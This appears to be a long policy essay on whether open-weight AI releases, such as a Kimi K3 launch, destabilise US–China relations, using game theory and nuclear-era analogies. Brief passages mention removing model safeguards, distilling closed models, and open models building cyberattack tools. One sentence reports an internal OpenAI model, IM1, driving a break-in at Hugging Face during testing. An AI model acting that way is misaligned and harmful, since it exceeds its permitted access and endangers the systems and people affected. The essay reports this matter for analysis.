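# Openness races and secrecy races in AI: does releasing model weights and methods destabilise relations between rival states?

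## What states release, what they keep, and what instability means

In an openness race in artificial intelligence (AI), each side releases more of what it has built, or releases it sooner, because the other side does. In a secrecy race, each side hides its progress and has to guess at the other's. Secrecy races were familiar from hidden weapons programmes long before AI. Openness races are a newer worry, and it is not obvious how giving something to everybody, including a rival, could make relations with that rival more dangerous.

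On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a large language model, and opened it to the public through its own apps. Eleven days later it published the model's weights, the 2.8 trillion numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds, for anyone to download. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed the strongest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though not by much on most of its tests. A Chinese company had therefore given everyone, including American companies and the American military, a model close to the best then on sale. Whether that should reassure or alarm Washington depends first on what exactly Moonshot released.

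### The layers of the stack

AI depends on several layers: chips, computing capacity, data, training methods, model weights, hosted services and applications. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to calling a whole system "open" or "closed", because different parties control different layers and each party can open or close its own. K3 illustrates their objection well.

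Moonshot had no advanced chip technology to release. Nvidia and Google dominate the design of advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the factories need. All of these firms are in the United States or in countries and territories friendly to it, and Washington uses export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad) to keep the best chips from China. White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware anyway. The company had not publicly responded to the accusation when the weights came out, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

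Computing capacity, or compute, means chips that are installed in a data centre and supplied with power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its compute. Publishing the weights did not share that compute, so anyone who wants to run the downloaded model must find their own. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) observes that "downloadable" and "usable" remain far apart for anyone without such a cluster. The figure of 64 is not a technical minimum. Nvidia's competitor AMD has described running K3 on a single server with eight of its own chips, though even that is far more than a small hospital or a university department is likely to have spare.

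Moonshot has not disclosed K3's training data or how it collected and labelled that data, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model.

Moonshot was freer with its methods, though it kept parts of the training process private. It released a 47-page technical report alongside the weights, describing how it trained the model and what went wrong along the way (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*). It also published three of the software tools it had used for training, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

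Control over weights is spread more widely than control over any other layer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish weights in China, Meta and OpenAI have done so in the United States, and Mistral does so in France. Moonshot released the weights of its K3 model under its own licence, which lets most people use the model freely. However, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

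Once the weights were released, Moonshot was also no longer the only company that could run K3 on its servers and sell access to it. Willison (2026) counted seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's price. Moonshot still runs its own coding and office assistants, but any other company can now build competing ones on K3, with the largest companies subject to a branding condition in the licence.

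A company made all these choices, not the Chinese state, though the state was not indifferent. The Wire China (2026) reports that the day after the launch, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize the chance to encourage open source, and gave a warning about AI in the same speech. American firms do not act as a bloc. By late July, about fifty companies, including OpenAI and Google, had reportedly backed a letter against sweeping limits on downloadable models, but Amazon and Anthropic had not signed it.

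Commey compares US and Chinese policies across the layers of the AI stack. The United States restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, supports open-weight models at home and wants its partners to buy the whole American stack. China is trying to replace foreign chips, promotes open-source communities abroad and regulates the AI services companies offer to its own public. Each government is therefore open in some layers and closed in others, so anyone who calls a country "open" needs to say which layer they mean.

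### Degrees of release

The model layers can be released to different degrees. The following table draws on a scale from the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.

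| Degree of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, since they cannot reach the model | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model through a particular app | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding its weights | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model on their own machines | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
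| Weights, data and code | Study how the developer made the model and, with enough compute, repeat the training | BLOOM, with some limits on use |

People usually call a model closed if it falls in the first four rows, where the developer keeps the weights and others reach the model through a service or not at all. K3 was in the second and third rows for eleven days, then moved to the fifth. Developers also choose how long to wait between announcing a model and releasing its weights. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, by Commey's count, while DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on the day it was announced in January 2025.

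Most of what appears from the fifth row down is not "open source" by the usual standard, though newspapers often call all of it that. Open-source software comes with few conditions on its use, and most developers who publish weights keep back the data and the training code. Willison gives Moonshot credit for consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

The table's last step, from weights to methods, matters a good deal for competition between states because weights and methods help different people. Someone who downloads K3's weights can run the model, fine-tune it, or strip out its safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests), but can't learn from the weights alone how to train its successor. Training code and a candid account of the training do help with that because, as Nobel and colleagues explain, they let others repeat the original work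 and perhaps improve on it.

Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of compute as its predecessor, K2, and credits a new architecture and better training and data recipes. If that figure is right and the methods carry over to other models, a laboratory with far more chips than Moonshot can use them in its next model. The more chips it has, the larger its gain, unless it had already found something as good. A ministry with no training cluster can do almost nothing with the methods, although it could rent a few servers and run the weights tomorrow. A country that publishes its methods may therefore give the most help to a rival with more compute.

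### Why a release is final, and why keeping a model back is leaky

Moonshot could close its subscriptions in July because it ran the servers, but it cannot shut off the weights in the same way. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody else has stored or reposted. A company that hosts its model can also fix a flaw for every user at once, while a developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

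Governments cannot take back released weights either. Commey notes that China's rules for public AI services give Beijing no power to recall copies held abroad. American chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Methods are at least as hard to take back, because researchers who have learned a technique cannot be made to forget it.

Publishing a model is irreversible, while a developer that keeps one closed can still publish it later. This is a reason for caution about release, but a weaker one because closed models sometimes leak.

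One of the leaks is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. They can do this without the other model's weights by asking it a great many questions and collecting the answers, so any model with a hosted service is exposed to some degree. Anthropic and American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Claude Fable 5. US officials distinguish between ordinary distillation, which is common in the industry, and extraction on a scale they regard as theft. The public evidence on K3 is thin. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) cites the model's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics as a possible sign of distillation, but putting less effort into those subjects would produce the same pattern.

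A substitute is any other route to a comparable capability, such as distillation, theft of the weights, a foreign release or independent development. Withholding a model from a rival achieves little if the rival can quickly find a good substitute.

### Two races at once

Moonshot's release of K3 is part of an openness race only if competitors' releases led Moonshot to publish it, or to publish it sooner, or if competitors now publish more in response. A company might also release weights to win customers or because its researchers believe in doing so, and the release would look the same to outsiders.

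Rival states can be in both races at once, because a state, or the firms within it, can release one model and hide a stronger one. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, sells hosted access to more capable models, and keeps some research models inside the company. It publicly identified one of these research models, IM1, in August 2026, after finding that the model had been the main driver of a break-in at Hugging Face during an internal test. A government could deliberately do the same, running a classified programme behind a generous public one.

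### What instability means

People use "destabilising" loosely, but the study of nuclear weapons provides stricter terms. Deterrence means discouraging an action by making its harmful consequences clear in advance. For example, a state holds back from a nuclear attack because it expects one in return. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, as when a missile shield looks to neighbours like preparation for a first strike. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict, because neither can tell whether the other is acting from caution or ambition.

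Strategists distinguish two kinds of stability. Arms-race stability means that neither side is driven to keep building or deploying faster because of the other. An AI laboratory has it if it can spend three more months on safety tests without fearing that a foreign competitor will use that time to get ahead. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking or sabotaging first once a crisis has begun. Missile submarines are the standard example, since a state that cannot find all of its rival's submarines has little to gain from a surprise attack. In AI, the worry would be a government that believes its rival is weeks away from a decisive system and concludes that it must disable the rival's data centre now.

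Openness may weaken arms-race stability while strengthening crisis stability, and much of the disagreement about openness comes from this difference. Suppose two rival states publish their best models every few months. Each may feel pressed to train and release models faster, which is bad for arms-race stability, but each also has a fair idea of what the other can do, so it has less reason to panic in a crisis. Secrecy could have the opposite effects, slowing the public pace but causing more alarm when something leaks.

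AI models also differ from missiles in that a state that publishes a model gives it to its rival too, while a state that builds a missile keeps it to itself. The release alone therefore opens no gap between the two states in that model. If openness races are dangerous, the danger must come from the pressure on each side to stay ahead of what is freely available, from third parties who could never have built such a model, or from a struggle over whose technology the rest of the world will depend on.

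There are three competing positions on whether openness destabilises relations between rival states. The first is that a state or its firms, if shut out of one layer of AI such as advanced chips, will release large amounts of work in the layers still open to them, and that the resulting openness race may be as destabilising as a secrecy race. The second is that secrecy is more dangerous, because rivals who can see and use each other's work have less reason to fear the worst. The third is that withholding powerful models is safer, because it delays the spread of dangerous capabilities and lets the developer shut off access.

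## The argument that a rival shut out of one layer floods the others

The flooding argument starts from a case in which one state controls the best chips and refuses to sell them to its rival. The rival's companies cannot catch up in hardware, so they compete in model weights and methods, which they release for free. This undercuts the leader's companies, which depend on charging for their models. The leader responds with free models of its own or with wider controls, but by then copies of the released weights and methods are on computers around the world, and no government can recall them.

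No single text makes the whole argument. Francis (2026), who runs a company that sells AI to police forces, comes closest in an essay published a month after the launch of Kimi K3. But he is concerned with American military strength and does not ask whether a race in openness is as dangerous as a race in secrecy. The missing steps come from other writers, most of whom were not writing about stability.

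### From chip controls to free models

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The next month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe the two events as shocks that made Chinese laboratories rush to develop their own models. Open-weight models soon became central to that effort.

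DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had five per cent of America's compute and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report his remark and interpret Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to the shortage. A country short of hardware can publish its models and let developers everywhere improve them. Publication also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their products to a model once they have its weights.

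The US government has had no legal means of stopping this. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the burden falls on different American companies at different layers. Export controls limit what Nvidia can sell to China, but they do not restrain the Chinese competition that OpenAI and Anthropic face.

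Two Chinese executives have explained why a company that is behind might publish its models instead of selling them cheaply. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's Chinese business, has said that Chinese companies share because they cannot win with closed models. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in March 2024, when his own models were still closed, that publishing would very likely be irrational if he had a leading model, but that laggards might do it "to stir things up". Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, collect both remarks, along with several motives that have little to do with American chip controls. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, also leaves open whether China chose openness or was pushed into it.

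### What the leader stands to lose

According to Francis, research and training can take up more than half of a major laboratory's compute costs, which the laboratory recovers by charging people to use the finished model. A company that downloads a free model skips those costs and charges only for running it. Kotasthane and colleagues note that the free model only has to be good enough for most customers to stop paying extra.

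Investors then have less reason to pay for the next model. Francis expects the damage to reach the armed forces eventually, because civilian customers finance models that the military also uses. The Free Press's *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) puts American companies' spending on data centres, chips and computing power at roughly $700 billion for 2026, and describes it as a bet that each advance will earn enough to fund the next. According to the article, both theft through distillation and ordinary competition undermine that bet.

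The blogger bturtel, in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, compares free AI models to subsidised Chinese manufacturing. Over several decades the Chinese state subsidised manufacturers that sold abroad at low prices, often at a loss. China ended up with 80 per cent of the solar supply chain and more than 70 per cent of electric vehicle production. American industry shrank, including parts the military relied on, and bturtel puts China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 230 times America's. Free models could affect AI similarly, though on a smaller scale. Laboratories would lose the power to set prices, and expensive training would become harder to justify. Engineers would learn to adapt other people's models, and fewer would know how to build one from scratch, much as the United States lost toolmakers when its factories moved abroad.

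bturtel admits several of the comparison's weak points. American companies can run Chinese models in American data centres without paying the developer anything (K3's licence has since changed this for the largest hosts). Customers can often switch models by editing one line of code, so a cheap model does not trap them the way a closed factory traps a country. The biggest American technology companies can also fund AI from their other businesses. bturtel thinks the strategy will almost certainly work less well than it did in manufacturing. Another difference is that American laboratories can learn a good deal from a published model with a candid technical report, while the buyer of an imported solar panel learns little about how to make one.

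Flooding a layer with open weights may do the most harm to the releasing company's domestic competitors, which complicates the argument. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, looked at prices in the days around Moonshot's launch of K3 and found the heaviest losses among its Chinese competitors. Shares in Zhipu, which had made the leading open-weight model until then, fell 35.1 per cent, while futures tied to OpenAI's expected share price fell 5.0 per cent. Other news was moving markets that week, so these figures do not measure K3's effect, but they fit Taboga's view that open weights redistribute profits within the industry rather than eliminate them.

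### Answering releases, wider controls and permanent copies

American companies have already responded by releasing open-weight models of their own. According to bturtel, OpenAI acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models were part of its reason for publishing gpt-oss. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, debuted with an open-weight model in the week of K3's launch. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents that release as part of a wider American effort to fight back. The OpenAI case is better evidence of an openness race because the company cited competitors' releases as a reason for its own.

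Many people want more open releases. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) urged Western developers to commit fully to cheap open models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) calls for stronger American support for open models, and Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, wants America and its allies to build them at scale instead of banning China's. Kotasthane and colleagues describe how the process could sustain itself. Free models push down what closed laboratories can charge, so more laboratories publish, which lowers prices again. In time this could continue without any Chinese releases.

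The other answer is for the government to impose controls. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that officials are considering limits on American firms' access to Chinese open models. Francis discusses a "soft ban", in which regulators don't formally prohibit foreign models but make large companies nervous about using them. He prefers that the government help pay for the most capable American models and keep their full abilities from the public. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recommends building an American alternative, finding out which Chinese models are in use, and penalising illicit copying of American ones.

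The same report compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models would be harder to remove because somebody can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without telling the customer where it came from.

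This permanence also affects the race itself. Rival states can agree to dismantle surplus missiles, but they cannot agree to withdraw published weights from circulation, so each round of competition starts from whatever earlier rounds released.

### When it pays to release

Yang's remark about laggards has a mathematical counterpart. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the AI race as a game between teams, which may be companies or countries. Each team either releases its model or keeps it closed. A team's position is a number that represents its scientific progress:

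μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + the sum of Δⱼᵢaⱼ over every other team j

Here dᵢ is where team i would stand if nobody released anything, and aᵢ is 1 if the team releases and 0 if not. The team gains δᵢ from its own release, through outsiders' bug fixes and improvements and a reputation that attracts recruits. It gains Δⱼᵢ from team j's release.

The race is winner-takes-all, so what a team cares about is its distance from its best competitor:

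uᵢ = μᵢ − the highest position among the other teams

The leading team has a positive payoff and every team behind it has a negative one. Releasing therefore benefits a team when its own gain, δᵢ, exceeds the resulting rise in its best competitor's position. The release may change which team is the best competitor.

Suppose teams A, B and C start at 100, 90 and 80. If B or C releases, it gains 6, A gains 2 and the other trailing team gains 9. If A releases, it gains 3 and each of the others gains 12. The table gives each team's position, with its payoff in brackets.

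| Who releases | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 (+10) | 90 (−10) | 80 (−20) |
| B only | 102 (+6) | 96 (−6) | 89 (−13) |
| C only | 102 (+3) | 99 (−3) | 86 (−16) |
| B and C | 104 (−1) | 105 (+1) | 95 (−10) |
| All three | 107 (−10) | 117 (+10) | 107 (−10) |

If nobody has released yet and B does, B gains 6 and A gains only 2, so B narrows A's lead by 4. C gains 9, but it is too far behind for B to mind.

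If C now stays closed, its best competitor is A, at 102. If C releases, B rises to 105 and replaces A as C's best competitor. C then faces a best competitor that is 3 higher, but C itself has risen by 6, so it releases too.

A would gain 3 by releasing but would give each of the others 12, so it stays closed whatever they do. The teams finish at 104, 105 and 95. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. A has gone from ten points ahead to one point behind, even though staying closed was its best choice.

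Mladenovic and colleagues also give a simpler test, under which release is safe if a team gains more from it than any other team does. B and C fail that test, since 9 is more than 6, but they still benefit from releasing. In the version of the game that allows partial release, C would publish only about six-sevenths of its work, because publishing more would put B ahead of A.

The result depends heavily on how much the leader, A, learns from the trailing teams' releases. If A gained 7 from each release instead of 2, neither B nor C would release anything. Mladenovic and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a weak team's release does little for the leaders. This assumption is less obvious for K3, whose published methods may help better-equipped laboratories most. The game also doesn't show that chip controls cause releases, because B and C would make the same choices whether chip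 controls or a lack of money or talent had put them behind.

The game also leaves out most of what would make an openness race dangerous. A release that helps criminals break into banks counts the same as one that helps people translate novels. Mladenovic and colleagues measure the social good by total progress, and by that measure the best outcome is for A to release as well, which would raise the total from 304 to 331. Every beneficiary is a competitor, so no third party downloads a model and uses it for something else. Each team chooses only once, so A cannot respond and the race cannot speed up. The game leaves out money too, so the claim about lost revenue has to rest on other evidence.

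Finally, every team in the game knows every number, so even when a closed team keeps its work to itself, the others know exactly how far it has got. Uncertainty is the most serious omission for a comparison with secrecy, and Mladenovic and colleagues suggest adding it in later work.

### Why such a race might be as dangerous as a secret one

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Alibaba's AI team cancelled its holiday travel and slept at the office until it had released a competing model. Kotasthane and colleagues cite his account as an example of fierce competition among Chinese companies. People working at that pace have little time for safety tests. When OpenAI published its open-weight model after testing, DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with models of similar ability and presented no comparable evaluations, according to the Centre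 for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. They may have run tests privately, but no common standard required them to show the results.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* warned of this soon after R1 appeared. It argued that a preoccupation with open models as a form of national power could set off a "reckless arms race", and that a United States that sidelined safety would make destabilising accidents more likely. Hurried release is a failure of arms-race stability. Laboratories racing in secret may neglect safety too, but they can switch off a faulty model, which a developer cannot do once others have downloaded the weights.

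What third parties do with the models is a greater risk to crisis stability. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committees, removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute. They also describe a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, which public reports attributed to somebody using a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

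If a similar incident hit American banks during a military standoff and investigators traced it to a Chinese model, Washington might have hours to decide whether Beijing was responsible or a gang that had downloaded the model. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that AI which shortens the time for human decisions in a crisis raises the risk of premature escalation. In a secrecy race, fewer people would have the means to cause such an incident, although theft could still give more people access. The think tank CNAS (2026) makes the related point that Chinese models can spread risks abroad without Beijing doing anything.

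Retaliation could spread the race to other layers. The United States can restrict chips further, and China can withhold models that others have come to depend on. China's Ministry of Commerce has already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang. Kotasthane and colleagues expect tougher chip controls to raise costs for Chinese laboratories and drive the smaller ones out of business, leaving a handful of large companies that Beijing could more easily order to stop publishing.

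Each new restriction shuts somebody out of another layer, so the flooding argument applies again. This mainly threatens arms-race stability, though it could also threaten crisis stability if one side thought it had to act first to avoid losing something essential. Francis's proposal shows how the openness race could also produce a secrecy race over the best models, if Washington pays for them and keeps them secret because weaker ones are free everywhere.

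The last danger is that a shrinking lead leaves the leader less time for restraint. A laboratory with a year's lead can give up three months of it for testing, but one with a ten-week lead probably won't. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios notes that ten weeks later K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the capabilities Amodei was talking about, but the committees' account of Zhipu's model in September suggests that the lead in hacking was shrinking. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that Beijing would be much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States were comfortably ahead.

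A shrinking lead therefore weakens arms-race stability, but its effect on crisis stability is less clear. Noahpinion also warns that a large and lasting lead for either country, especially in hacking, could upset the balance of power between them. If so, a flood of free models that kept their capabilities close might make each country less afraid of sudden defeat, even while making both reluctant to slow down.

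### Trade competition or an arms race?

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these facts and describe them as ordinary trade. A newcomer undercuts established firms, customers save money, and the established firms ask their government for help. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that people will adopt the best models wherever they come from unless trade barriers stop them, and that calls to restrict Chinese models usually come with little or no evidence of a threat to national security. K3 was also not especially cheap. By Taboga's figures, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.40 for Zhipu's slightly weaker GLM-5.2. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars generally do not describe AI competition as a whole as an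 arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military uses.

The sceptic is right about most of the released models. A Chinese model that answers Airbnb's customers is a commercial product, and its success benefits Airbnb and takes business from another supplier. The comparison with solar panels fails for the strongest models because someone can retrain them to attack a bank. The same weights can write software for a shop or find the flaws in a hospital's network, and the developer cannot control which use a downloader chooses.

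Arms-race stability also depends on how governments react, whatever the product is. If Washington and Beijing each build faster because they fear falling behind, a price war between companies can have some of the effects of an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* leaves open whether the AI competition is a real arms race or ordinary modernisation, but notes that arms races between existing rivals, such as the United States and China, have been associated with a markedly higher probability of war.

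*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race leads governments to weaken safety rules at home and settle for vague promises abroad, because each fears that a binding rule would make it lose the lead. Officials who treat every cheap Chinese model as a weapon could therefore bring about the hurried releases that proponents of the flooding argument warn of.

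## The argument that secrecy is the greater danger and openness steadies rivals

The case against secrecy between rivals is older than AI. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, concluded that America's monopoly could not last and that keeping its methods secret offered no adequate defence. It warned that if each nation developed atomic weapons in secret, the secrecy itself would be "a constant source of fear, incitement and friction".

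People who favour openness in AI similarly argue that if a government cannot see what its rival is building, it has to plan for the worst and may race or attack because of something that does not exist.

### What the nuclear scientists meant by openness

The consultants first considered, then rejected, a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and use inspectors to enforce the ban. Peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps, so inspectors would have had to judge what a factory's owners intended. One type of uranium plant alone would have needed about 300 inspectors. A nation that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have had a strong reason to cheat itself.

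Barnard and colleagues proposed instead that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. If a country then opened its own mine, that alone would be a warning, whatever it said the uranium was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be alerted and could take over the plants on theirs. The plan was feasible only because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which occurs in rich deposits in relatively few places.

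Under the plan from Acheson's committee, the United States would share its knowledge in stages, starting with theory and ending with how to build a bomb. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by up to a year. It thought this acceptable because other governments could not agree to a plan they did not understand.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had been close to the wartime bomb project, wanted openness to go much further. Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, published the advice he had been giving American leaders since 1944. He had told President Roosevelt that preventing "a competition prepared in secrecy" would require openness about industry and military preparations, and that states were unlikely to accept this without a guarantee of common security. By 1948 talks at the United Nations had stalled,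 and Bohr wanted the United States to make the first offer of mutual openness. If its rivals accepted, each side could judge the other's real position, and if they refused, they would in effect admit that their cause could not bear scrutiny.

Bohr did not want to abolish privacy. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr thought people needed room to make mistakes, but that anything that might threaten the world's security had to be open to the world (quoted by johnw in *Bohr sees a second chance and ups*).

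Bohr wanted governments to know what the others were doing, and the consultants wanted to take the dangerous materials out of every government's hands. Neither suggested giving everyone a bomb. A company that publishes a model's weights, by contrast, hands over the model itself but reveals little about what else it has built.

### Why a secret project invites attack

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended developing AI with general human-level abilities through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs behind such proposals are also reasons to expect an attack. They focus on superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks.

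Supporters of a race believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including a way to escape nuclear retaliation. They also believe that governments understand this and care above all about survival. But if both beliefs are true, China's government has good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it could no longer defend itself. It might try a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

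Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid the danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project on this scale would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Finally, China might believe it could win, and so prefer racing to attacking. That would require a very close race, in which neither side could spare time for safety.

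Better security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the weights and research, China keeps pace and the American project gains little. If they cannot, China has more reason to attack. Tight security would also concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy.

An advocate of open models could argue that publishing removes this dilemma, because the United States would give away what spies might otherwise steal, and China would have less to fear and less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman do not make this argument. They want states to agree not to build superintelligence and to verify that nobody is building it. Publishing would reassure China by keeping the race close, and Katzke and Futerman expect safety to suffer in a close race.

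The danger of attack also depends on how suddenly AI's military benefits would arrive. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) compare two cases. If the benefits grow gradually, a state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they come in a jump, it may decide that a war now would be less damaging than its later position. Secrecy makes the second case harder to rule out, because a government that cannot follow its rival's progress cannot tell whether a jump is close.

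### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. People who think states might be unable to avoid a race, even if it is dangerous for everyone, usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

The table shows both games for two states, A and B, with A's payoff first. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers. The prisoner's dilemma is the same except that a state that races alone gets 12 instead of 2.

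| What the states do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 12 instead of 10 by racing if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. A therefore races either way, as does B, and both get 1 when they could have had 10. Openness would not help, because A would race even if it knew that B was holding back.

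In the trust dilemma, A gets 10 if both A and B hold back and 2 if A races alone. Katzke and Futerman think that even an unopposed racer would risk losing control of the superintelligence, or would give the few people who controlled it enough power to end democracy at home. A still prefers to race if B is racing. A's choice therefore depends on whether it believes B will race, and openness could change that belief.

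A does not need to be certain that B will hold back. If A thinks the probability of this is p, holding back gives A an average payoff of 10p, while racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is greater than 1/9. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification could sustain an agreement.

They also give an example of how beliefs about a rival can drive a state to build superintelligence. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. If inspections persuaded the United States that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5 per cent, it would do better to hold back.

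The weak point is the payoff for holding back alone, which is 0 in the table, only slightly worse than the 1 each state gets if both race. But Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, so a state that held back alone would be at its rival's mercy. If that payoff were −80, A would have to be about 91 per cent sure that B would hold back before doing so itself.

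Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race might end in war or human extinction, so racing together should have a very low value too. The disagreement is about how dangerous a government thinks the race is. Leaders who are confident they can avoid war and control what they build will value racing alone at 12, and for them the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to show that a state is complying without exposing so much that it endangers that state. Katzke and Futerman accept that this probably rules out arms control for AI in general, since the same models have civilian and military uses. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because satellites and other intelligence could detect the huge data centres it would probably need.

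They add that better algorithms could make those data centres smaller and an agreement harder to verify. This complicates the case for openness of every kind. If compute-saving methods like those Moonshot published with K3 keep improving and spreading, a secret project will need fewer chips, so publishing methods could make it harder to know who is building what.

### Three claims about openness

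Arguments for open models often combine three claims: that openness removes the fear of a hidden breakthrough, that nobody can gain a decisive advantage from something everyone has, and that restrictions drive AI development into secrecy. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Bohr feared hidden breakthroughs. Publishing weights does little to ease that fear, because a published model shows only the minimum its developer can do. China could learn nothing from OpenAI's gpt-oss models about IM1, the research model that OpenAI was keeping private. The openness Bohr proposed would have covered such a model, since he wanted every major technical enterprise, including military ones, open to international control. Pruet and colleagues warn that without such access, a rival may find it essentially impossible to detect an advance made inside a small data centre.

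They also point out that knowing more about a rival does not always calm a government. It can make the government overconfident about winning a war, or reveal a weakness in the other side's defences. A state that is far behind may be safer if its rival has to guess how strong it is.

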